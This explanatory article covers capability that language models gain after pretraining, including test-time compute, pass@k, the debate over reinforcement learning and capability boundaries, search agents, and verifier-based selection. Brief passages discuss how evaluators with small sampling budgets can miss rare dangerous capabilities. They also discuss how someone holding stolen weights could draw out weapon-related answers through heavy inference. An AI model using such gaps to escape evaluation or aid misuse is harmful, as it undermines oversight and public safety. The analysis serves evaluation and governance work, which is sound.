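# Capability gained after pretraining: test-time optimisation, adaptive inference, tools, and the control of deployed models

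## What happens to a model after training ends

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its abilities depend mostly on its *weights*, the numbers (many billions in a leading model) that are set during training and normally stay fixed after release. For years, the reliable way to get a more capable model was to train a larger one on more data. Developers can now also make a model more capable while someone is using it, with little or no change to its weights. They can let it use more computation on a question, train it further on the spot, or give it tools such as a search engine. The model can then solve problems that it fails when a user asks once and takes the first reply.

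According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, improvements in AI capability once came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in initial training, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use.

### From training to an answer

Developers produce the weights in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Post-training* then refines the model. Developers may train it further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The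 reward can be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is right.

Everything after that is *inference*, which means running the trained model to produce output. Suppose someone enters a riddle from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned? Software first splits the riddle into *tokens*, pieces of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. The model passes these through its weights and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an end marker. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the next person to enter the riddle uses the same ones, though the random picks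 may lead to a different answer.

A system that replied immediately said "sugar cube", explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A *reasoning* system first produced a chain of thought, which is intermediate text on the way to an answer. It considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejected the pencil and the candle because making or using them doesn't require them to be up high or drowned, and chose coffee. One riddle proves very little, and the two systems may well differ in their training as well as in the length of their output, but the example illustrates the mechanism. Each token takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic whether the question is hard or easy, so a system that commits to an answer in its first few words has only a few passes through the weights in which to find it. Writing out candidates gives it more passes, and each later pass can use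 what the earlier ones produced. The extra text doesn't always help, because chains of thought are sometimes irrelevant or repetitive.

Almost everyone who uses a model uses it as part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The *harness*, or scaffolding, is the software around a model that runs its tools, keeps its memory and assembles the text it reads next. A *deployed system* consists of the weights, the harness, the tools, the permissions and the computing budget. Changing any of these can change what the system can do.

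### What can be added during use

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, divide the methods of improving a model in use by asking whether they spend computation or update state. Spending computation, which the field calls test-time scaling, has this form:

output = F(model, question; c)

Here c is the budget: the number of attempts, reasoning steps, rounds of checking or calls to a tool. The weights inside the model stay frozen. For the riddle, raising c might mean a longer chain of thought, or twenty separate answers and a vote. Updating state, which the field calls test-time learning, looks different:

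new state = Update(old state; inputs, feedback)

The state can be the weights themselves, a small module attached to them, a tuned prompt or an external memory. The inputs are whatever the system receives in use, and any feedback comes from users, tools or the environment. For example, a system might train briefly on similar riddles before answering one (test-time training), or store a note on what worked last time.

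Extra computation by default leaves no lasting gain, so the system has to repeat the work, and someone has to pay for it again, when a similar question comes along, whereas an update to the system's state persists. This difference matters a lot for control. A cap on the computation budget limits whatever depends on that budget, but a system that updates its own state may differ within days from the one an evaluator examined.

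A running model uses a store called a KV cache to keep intermediate results for the text it has already processed, so that it does not have to compute them again. The cache changes with every token, but Niu and colleagues do not count this as updating state because it is part of ordinary inference. Their test is whether information from use triggers a change to a designated writable store, which the running system then reuses.

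Tools are the remaining addition. Niu and colleagues classify them as a way of spending computation, because a model can call a calculator without any change to its weights. This is accurate but leaves out differences that matter for control, so it makes sense to treat tools separately. As the survey points out, further computation inside the model cannot supply evidence that the model lacks, or an independent check on its answers. A search engine can supply the evidence, and a program that runs the model's code can supply the check. A tool may also let the system act, for example by sending a message, altering a file or buying something, which a chain of thought of any length cannot do on its own.

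Spending and updating can overlap. A system that searches for an hour and writes its findings into a memory does both. So does test-time reinforcement learning, in which a system spends computation answering a question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and updates its weights to make that answer more likely. If the most common answer is wrong, this reinforces the error. The same component can also serve either purpose. A program that checks candidate solutions is part of spending when it only selects the current output, but part of updating when its results are used to change the model.

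Computation during use can also end up in weights more slowly, when a developer collects a model's outputs and trains a later model on them. Niu and colleagues exclude this from their subject because the improvement reaches users only through a separate round of training. This practice still makes it harder to account for training and use separately. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of its o1 model to generate training data for its successor, o3.

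### How to read a compute figure

Computation is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The European Union's AI Act uses a training total of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that face additional requirements.

Suppose that a model uses 10¹² FLOP per token and that its exam score rises with the length of its reasoning as follows. The figures are invented.

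| Tokens per question | FLOP per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 40% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁶ | 50% |
| 100,000 | 10¹⁷ | 60% |

Charts of such results generally use a *logarithmic axis*, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The three rows are then evenly spaced and form a straight line, which looks like steady progress. On an ordinary axis the curve would flatten sharply, because the first ten points of improvement take 9,000 extra tokens and the next ten take 90,000. A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore shows that returns are diminishing, but also that they have not stopped within the range measured.

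In the same example, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses as much computation as generating a billion answers of 10,000 tokens each. One user can therefore use a hundred times as much computation on a hard question, and the total will still be tiny compared with training. Doing this for every question would be expensive for a company that serves millions of people. Ord calculates that if each task needs a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can run only one hundredth as many copies of the model.

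Ord, relying on a 2023 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, suggests that ten times the inference on a task can improve performance about as much as three to ten times the pretraining compute, with gains that often level off after a few orders of magnitude. This estimate is a useful rough guide, but it should not carry much weight on its own because the analysis predates models trained specifically to reason at length.

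### o1 and after

The first prominent model of that kind was o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. Prompting models to write out their steps was already an established technique. OpenAI added reinforcement learning on the chains of thought, which made the model better at breaking problems down, catching its own mistakes and changing its approach. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that accuracy on a mathematics examination rose with the computation used in this reinforcement learning and with the computation used during the test, plotting each on a chart with logarithmic axes.

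On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-problem mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. Its later model o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and ranking 1,000 answers with a separately learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

The first step in the climb from 12% to 93%, which reached 74%, combined new training with longer output. Only the later gains come from additional computation on the same model, and the last of them also uses a scorer. In the appendix to the announcement, GPT-4o scored 9.3% on single attempts, and a vote among 64 answers raised its score there only to 13.4%. The same procedure raised o1's score by about nine points. Post-training had increased how much the model gained from extra computation, as well as how well it did without any. These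 are the company's own measurements on a very short exam, though nothing in the later record suggests that the direction of the effect was wrong.

OpenAI also tested a version of o1, further trained in programming, under the conditions of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many candidate programs, chose which 50 to submit, and scored 213 points. Random submissions would have averaged 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362 without any selection strategy, which was above the threshold for a gold medal. The model's measured programming ability therefore depended on how its submissions were selected and how many were allowed.

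Not everyone saw a general advance. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested o1 with the same harness it had used for other models and reported only modest scores. It asked why o1's results were better in mathematics and programming. A year later, Ord answered that extra inference helps most where someone can objectively verify a solution, and also on tasks that take people a long time or many steps. In 2025, reasoning systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level.

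By late 2026, users of leading models can choose how much computation a model uses to answer. OpenAI's developer documentation lists effort settings that range, depending on the model, from "none" to "max", and a separate "pro" mode that does still more work. Within a setting, the models still use fewer tokens on simple tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra does not allow reasoning to be switched off. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Astra came out on 17 November and is priced at $40 per million output tokens. Reasoning may take anywhere from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, which users do not see but are billed for as output. At Astra's price, 500 tokens cost two cents and 50,000 cost two dollars, so the cost of reasoning can differ a hundredfold between two answers from the same weights.

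Developers can cap the tokens in a response, and the specification page for the preceding flagship, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a maximum output of 128,000 tokens. But a harness can call a model repeatedly, so a cap on one response does not limit the total tokens a system uses on a task. Performance at a given number of tokens also varies between models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks from fewer output tokens. If so, a fixed token budget may constrain a newer model less than an older one.

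### Two questions

The capability a model gains after training may have been in its weights all along, with longer reasoning or repeated attempts merely bringing it out. If a model produces a correct answer once in a thousand tries, it is reasonable to say that it could already solve the problem, but equally reasonable to say that it has not solved anything if it cannot recognise the right answer. Where a checker, a tool or fresh feedback supplied what was missing, at least part of the gain came from outside the weights. The source of the gain affects how far these methods can go, since a search through what a model already contains should run out sooner than a process that keeps taking in new information.

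The capability of a deployed model is hard to measure or limit. The developer tests the model with a particular inference budget and harness, but a customer may run it with a larger budget and other tools. A law based on training compute does not account for compute used afterwards. Ord points out that the expense of heavy inference makes stolen weights less attractive to a thief who hopes to serve a large market. That expense would deter someone much less if they wanted only a few very good answers, for instance about a chemical or biological weapon, and with that much inference, more models would be good enough for the purpose.

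## What it means for a system to exceed its pretrained model

People tend to say a model has become more capable when it does better after further training or with more computation. This can mean three things. The system may succeed more often on problems that the pretrained model already solved occasionally. It may solve problems that the pretrained model never solved within a stated budget, such as 256 attempts. Or it may have something that the pretrained model lacked, such as a fact absent from the pretraining data.

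Evaluators use *elicitation* to mean trying to bring out the best performance a model can already give. This includes making an occasional success reliable, but not supplying a fact the model lacks. Most of the disagreement is about problems the pretrained model never solved in testing, because a long run of failures may mean that the model cannot solve a problem or only that it rarely succeeds.

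### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and over a 99% chance in 500.

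Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers generate a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right and we want pass@3. Of the 120 ways to pick three attempts, 56 contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula would give 49%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the counting formula is right on average for any k up to n.

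Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems. Two models with the same average at k = 1 can have very different averages at higher k. For example, one model might always solve 30 problems out of 100 and never solve the rest, while another has a 30% chance of solving each problem. Both score 30% at k = 1, but at k = 10 the first still scores 30% and the second scores 97%.

Pass@k shows what a model can produce at all, whether or not anyone can pick out the correct attempt.

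### A boundary needs a budget

The *capability boundary* of a system is the set of problems it can solve at least once. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally as the set of problems on which the chance of success stays above zero given unlimited attempts.

Taken literally, this definition includes almost everything. At each step, ordinary sampling gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, so every finite text also has a probability above zero. Any problem whose solution fits the permitted length is therefore within the boundary of every model, even an untrained one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, acknowledge that even tokens drawn at random would produce a correct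 solution with enough attempts. Producing one particular 100-token text this way from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 10^500 attempts.

Real systems often cut off unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues sample with top-p set to 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Some texts then have no chance of being produced, so the boundary excludes something even with unlimited attempts. But this boundary depends on a setting that a user can easily change, so it is a poor description of what the weights contain.

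A capability boundary is therefore informative only at a finite budget, which has to include the number of attempts, the length of each attempt, the sampling settings and, for a system that uses tools, the number of rounds in which it may act. Even at a fixed budget, zero successes do not show that a model cannot solve a problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate that if a model fails 256 independent attempts, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1.2%. By the same formula, the bound after 64 failures is about 4.6%. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts more often than not.

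Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. Answers on the AIME, a mathematics exam, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. They looked at AIME problems that a pretrained model solved in under 5% of attempts, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the six they could judge. For a model trained further with reinforcement learning, they found one for four of six. On an easier set of school problems, the pretrained model had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 and the trained one for 23 of 25. The samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains most of the pretrained model's rare successes.

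The range of problems a model can solve at a finite budget can also change while its weights stay the same. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compares pass@k on factual questions with a model's reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the score for every model and dataset tested, and the gap often grew as k increased. Many of these facts must already have been in the weights, since reasoning gave the model no outside source to consult. So a system that solves problems previously out of reach at a given budget hasn't necessarily learned anything new.

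### Something the model lacked

Sampling alone cannot show that a model lacks a capability altogether, because no number of failures proves that the probability of success is zero. A better argument starts from what the model had the chance to learn and what information the current task provides. In *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025) apply this argument to a case simple enough to solve mathematically. They train a small network to find the hidden coefficients of a linear formula from examples in its prompt, as one might work out the price of each item from several shopping bills. During use, the network can take several steps, each correcting the previous estimate.

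Javanmard and colleagues treat independent patterns in the data as skills. In their formula, each reasoning step multiplies the remaining error in a skill by roughly 1 − r, where r compares the skill's strength in the current examples with its strength in training. If r is 0.9, one step leaves a tenth of the error and two steps leave a hundredth. If training barely covered the skill, r might be 3, and the error doubles with each step, so longer reasoning makes the answer worse. If the current examples contain no information about the skill, r is 0 and the error never shrinks. The experiments extend this only to the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, so large reasoning systems may behave differently. The result for r = 0 is the most general of the three, because computation alone cannot supply missing evidence.

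### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the hardest method to classify because it changes the weights but trains the model on text that the model itself wrote.

In mathematics and programming, the usual form is called RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each training problem the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and an automatic checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, then computes an *advantage* for each answer:

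advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so, as Cai and colleagues point out, the reward provides no training signal on the problems the model most needs to learn.

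This suggests that RLVR can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. Yue and colleagues tested the idea on models with 7 to 32 billion weights, using mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models (the versions before reinforcement learning) caught up and overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva problem set, a 32-billion-weight base model led its trained counterpart by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

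Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model could have produced the trained model's solutions. The base model assigned them probabilities as high as those of its own more typical answers, though this test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. In a broader comparison, the base model also solved nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model solved. They conclude that the training made successful reasoning easier to sample without creating new reasoning. By contrast, a distilled model, which was trained on solutions written by a stronger model, scored well above its base at every k.

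*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, includes a more general argument that reinforcement learning cannot expand what a model can do because it never introduces token choices outside the base model's distribution. But ordinary sampling gives every text some probability, so no training method could introduce a text from outside the distribution, and the argument would imply that distillation cannot expand what a model can do either. The measurements at finite k are much better evidence for the sceptical view.

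Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) dispute the measure, arguing that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses. If so, a base model's lead at large k may come partly from right answers reached by wrong reasoning. This criticism is fair for mathematics benchmarks that check only the final answer. It is weaker for programming, where a candidate program is very unlikely to pass the tests by luck, and where Yue and colleagues found the same pattern.

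Another reply is that the measurements are correct, but the total number of problems a model can solve can fall even as it learns to solve new ones, if it loses more than it gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems while training a 7-billion-weight mathematics model. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number that had been solvable no longer were, so pass@256 fell.

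They explain the losses with the pass@k formula. If a model gets one of eight attempts right, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at that rate its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is indistinguishable from 100%. Further training on the problem cannot raise pass@256, but it concentrates probability on the solutions the model already prefers, and rarer solutions to other problems can disappear. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, average single-attempt success on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

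Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The advantages on these problems are not zero because their version of the algorithm gives a failed answer a reward of −1 and does not subtract the group average. Training can therefore push probability away from wrong answers even when it has no right answer to reinforce. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they report. A refined version of the method matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point on three benchmarks, and beat it by ten points, or three problems out of thirty, on the 2025 AIME. These results show that the fall in pass@k depends on how the training is done, but they are weak evidence for a large expansion.

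Formatting also affects such comparisons. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct result wherever it appeared in an answer, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Part of the apparent improvement in reasoning after a short period of reinforcement learning comes from the model learning to present its answer in the expected form.

Cai and colleagues report the largest expansion. They sample each training problem 256 times to find those the model rarely or never solves, and have a stronger model write solutions to a few of them. They train on these solutions, then apply ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeat the cycle three times. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5.

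The five base models together had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The new training made 226 of these solvable, but the total of unsolved problems fell only to 350, which implies that about 38 previously solved problems became unsolved. Such an imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the teacher's solutions, though only 20 to 43 in each round, added new information. The experiment compares the base model, ordinary reinforcement learning and the full procedure, so we cannot tell from it how much the solutions would have achieved on their own. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation expands the boundary, so the two results are compatible.

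The starting scores may also understate what one of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, could already do, perhaps because of a length limit or a problem with the answer format. It had already been trained on long reasoning, yet it solved only 15.2% of the problems in a standard mathematics set at the first attempt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without that training, solved 49.8%. The DeepSeek model accounts for 161 of the 538 unsolved problems.

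The effect of reinforcement learning alone also varied widely around its average. The change in pass@256 ranged from a loss of 18.2 points for a Llama model on one benchmark to a gain of 24.4 points for a Qwen model on another. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a consensus that the method mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of the model's abilities. That view could be consistent with the spread in these results.

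Factual recall fits the sceptical view better. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning did substantially better on factual questions at up to 64 attempts, but that the gap narrowed steadily as the number of attempts rose towards 256. The training had made it much easier to obtain facts that the model had rarely produced before.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning reliably makes successes more frequent and sometimes lets a model solve problems it previously could not solve in a few hundred attempts. In its standard form, however, it often leaves the model unable to solve at least as many problems that it could solve before. The evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, and commercial systems tend to mix methods. In an online discussion of the result, *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity*,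 one commenter points out that DeepSeek-R1 combines reinforcement learning with supervised training, so a fair test would have to use R1-Zero, the version that does not mix the two. The findings about reinforcement learning alone therefore do not set a limit on what developers can achieve after pretraining.

### When the system can search

A model that answers from memory gets no new information between attempts, whereas an agent acts, sees the result and can use it to decide what to do next. Zhai and colleagues argued in April 2026 that this difference changes the answer to the question of whether a system exceeds its pretrained model. They proposed a measure called PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction. When T is zero, this is ordinary pass@k.

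They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with about 7 billion weights, and gave it one tool, a keyword search over ten paragraphs. Two of the paragraphs contained the evidence for the question and eight were distractions. There were three kinds of test problem, with 100 of each:

- mathematics problems, without the search tool, as a control;
- comparison questions, which need two separate searches that the agent can plan from the question itself;
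- bridge questions, such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality.

Zhai and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the same 200 problems, half comparison questions and half bridge questions. One version learned by imitating 200 worked examples, built from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs hold the evidence. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with groups of eight attempts, up to five search rounds per attempt, and a reward of 1 only for the correct final answer. The researchers then gave each version 64 attempts at every test problem, again with up to five search rounds per attempt, and counted the problems it solved at least once.

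| Solved at least once, out of 100 | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The main result comes from the bridge questions, where the base model was slightly ahead of the reinforcement-learning version on a single attempt, by 36.3% to 33.5%. The order reversed at around four attempts, and the trained version's lead grew to four points at 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where the trained model led on a single attempt but fell behind with more attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the agent slightly less reliable but expanded what it could do.

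But the expansion is very small. The reinforcement-learning version solved five bridge questions that the base model did not, and lost one that the base model had solved. The two models differ on only these six questions. If the training had made no difference, each of the six would be equally likely to favour either model, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as five to one would be about 0.22, which is compatible with chance by the usual statistical standards.

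Other results in the study also show that the counts can easily shift by a few problems. A copy of the model saved after 850 of the 1,000 training steps solved 78 bridge questions, as did a variant with an extra reward for exploration, whose training stopped early. The final model solved 80 questions with two rounds of search, 78 with three and 81 with five. In the mathematics control, where training on search questions should have had little effect, the imitation version solved five more problems than the base model, a bigger difference than the one behind the main claim.

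The comparison between the two training methods is stronger. Reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that imitation missed, and the reverse happened once. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Imitation also made the agent's searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the agent used an average of about 15 different search sequences after imitation, compared with 40 for the base model and 45 after reinforcement learning. This would help explain why the agent's boundary shrank after imitation. However, each training method was run only once, and the probability calculation does not account for variation between runs.

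Even if the five new questions are real gains, they don't show that the base model lacked an ability. Zhai and colleagues describe them as outside the base agent's capability at any sampling budget, which 64 attempts cannot establish. They also found that reinforcement learning mainly shifted probability towards strategies the base model already used, and added few new ones. In all five cases, the base model found the right first paragraph but failed to turn it into a good second search, while the trained model copied the name it needed straight from the paragraph. Training seems to have strengthened a weak tendency the base model already had, a process Zhai and colleagues call *reweighting*.

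Search made a much bigger difference than either kind of training. The base model solved 3 of the 100 bridge questions at least once without search, 67 with a single search per attempt, and 77 with five rounds. With only one search, the model apparently recalled or guessed the missing link in many cases, although Zhai and colleagues had argued that no number of such attempts could answer a question that needs two searches.

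Extra rounds can also lower an agent's success rate. The base model's single-attempt success rate on comparison questions fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five. The study includes a proof that PASS@(k,T) never falls as T increases, because an agent can leave the additional rounds unused. The proof assumes that having the option to search further does not change how the agent behaves, but it seems to have done so here.

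### Making a rare success frequent

The difference between a rare ability and an absent one matters for control because people can make a rare success frequent. If a model completes a dangerous task once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who tries it 64 times has only a 6% chance of seeing a success and may well report that the model can't do it. A user who makes 5,000 attempts will almost certainly get a success, but also needs a way to recognise it.

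Someone who can train the model doesn't have to keep generating thousands of attempts. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) explains why researchers treat pass@k as a measure of a model's potential: reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 0.8% of the time, so training starts slowly. At 1% the figure is 7.7%, and at 10% it is 57%. As the success rate rises, each round of training has more correct solutions to reinforce.

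A test that counts only first attempts is a poor measure of how close a model is to succeeding regularly. Giving the same model many attempts at each task (a large k) can reveal rare successes before anyone has made them common. If an ability depends on something the model lacks, such as a document or a stronger model's solutions, a developer may be able to restrict access to the missing part. But an ability that is merely rare is already in the weights, and anyone who obtains them can try to strengthen it.

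## Longer reasoning, repeated sampling and search with fixed weights

If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, someone who can't retrain it can still let it try a hundred times. Perhaps one of the answers will be right, and they will need a way to find it. Longer reasoning, voting, checking and search all leave the weights unchanged, but they differ in how they produce candidate answers and what information they use to choose between them.

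### One long attempt or many separate ones

Longer reasoning lets a model build on partial results, recheck a calculation or drop an approach that isn't working. Developers can encourage it in training, as OpenAI did with o1, or use software that makes the model continue when it would have stopped. However, longer reasoning adds no new evidence, and each step depends on the ones before it, so an early misreading of the question can make all the later steps wrong.

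Repeated sampling starts again from the question each time, so an error in one attempt doesn't carry over to the next. The attempts can also run in parallel. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) distinguishes the total tokens a method uses from its sequential tokens, those it must produce in order. Eight attempts of 10,000 tokens each use 80,000 tokens in total, but with enough hardware they take no longer than one attempt. A single chain of 80,000 tokens takes about eight times as long.

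Interest in repeated sampling grew after *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. The paper measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, also called pass@k. In mathematics, programming and formal proofs, coverage kept rising as the number of attempts grew by several orders of magnitude. The model could solve many of the problems, but only rarely did so on a given attempt.

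A model's average success rate is a poor guide to how fast its coverage will rise with more attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, at 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Its success rate averaged 27% across the problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but the measured success rates for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

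Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding a second one. Splitting the attempts between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B raised success by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the five points expected if the two models failed independently.

### Majority vote

The simplest way to choose an answer is to sample many complete attempts, extract the final answer from each and return the most common one. Researchers call this *self-consistency*.

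Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. If no single wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time, a vote among enough attempts will almost certainly produce the right answer. But if the model makes the same mistake 45% of the time, the vote will almost certainly produce that mistake, so voting is worse than a single attempt, which has a 30% chance of being right.

Majority voting estimates which answer the model gives most often, without adding information about the problem. This helps when correct attempts agree and mistakes vary. More attempts make the estimate more precise, but once the winner is clear they don't change the result. In the MATH data that Iyengar analysed, majority voting stayed near 43% while coverage reached 98%, so for more than half of the problems the right answer appeared at least once but did not win the vote.

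Voting also requires answers that can match exactly. It suits numbers and multiple-choice letters, but works poorly for computer programs and essays, because two good answers are seldom identical.

### Best-of-N and the imperfect verifier

In *best-of-N*, the system generates N attempts, and a verifier checks each one. The system returns an attempt the verifier accepted, or the one with the highest score. The verifier might be a proof checker, a set of tests for a program, a *reward model* (a model trained to score answers) or another language model acting as a judge. Unlike a vote, a verifier can pick out a correct answer that appears only once.

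How much information a check on a model's answer adds depends on the kind of check. Running a program on a test case shows how the program behaves on that case, which the model may have been unable to predict. Using a language model as a judge adds less information, because the judge may accept the same mistakes that the first model made.

Even a small rate of false acceptance can do a lot of damage when correct attempts are rare. Take 10,000 attempts with a 1% success rate, so that 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones accepts 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones, so only 34% of the accepted answers are right. If it wrongly accepts 0.1%, about ten wrong answers get through and 91% of the accepted answers are right. Doubling the number of attempts doubles both groups and leaves the percentage where it was. In general,

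share of accepted answers that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the model's success rate, t is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the corresponding share of wrong answers for a verifier that accepts every right answer, and notes that this share does not depend on the number of attempts.

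The number of attempts does affect how often the system has anything to return. If it picks at random among the accepted answers and counts as failing when there are none, Iyengar shows that

chance of success = (share of accepted answers that are right) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt. For a model that is right 1% of the time, this gives:

| Attempts | Perfect verifier | Wrongly accepts 0.1% | Wrongly accepts 2% |
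|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 60.9% | 31.9% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 91.0% | 33.6% |

The worst of these verifiers lowers performance by less than one percentage point with ten attempts, but by 66 points with a thousand. A developer who tries a method on a small budget could therefore conclude that the verifier is good enough, and find out otherwise only after paying for many more attempts.

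Extra attempts can also make a system less trustworthy. If a verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers and the model makes 100 attempts at a problem it cannot solve, there is an 87% chance that the verifier will accept at least one of them. With fewer attempts, the system would more often return no answer, which is usually better than returning a wrong one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the problem in programming. They let models retry until a program passed the HumanEval benchmark's standard tests, then ran the accepted programs on a more thorough set of hidden tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each wrong program, the best number of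 attempts was often five or fewer, even though they treated computation as free.

In the same research, Iyengar confirms Stroebl and colleagues' finding that stronger models' wrong programs are *more* likely to pass the standard tests. The rate ran from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's wrong programs are often nearly right. Despite the apparent conflict with the previous result, both can hold because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose that a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. Among the programs that pass, 97% of the strong model's are right, compared with 88% of the weak model's. Even a single unchecked program from the strong model is therefore more likely to be right than a program from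 the weak model that has passed the tests, however many attempts the weak model makes.

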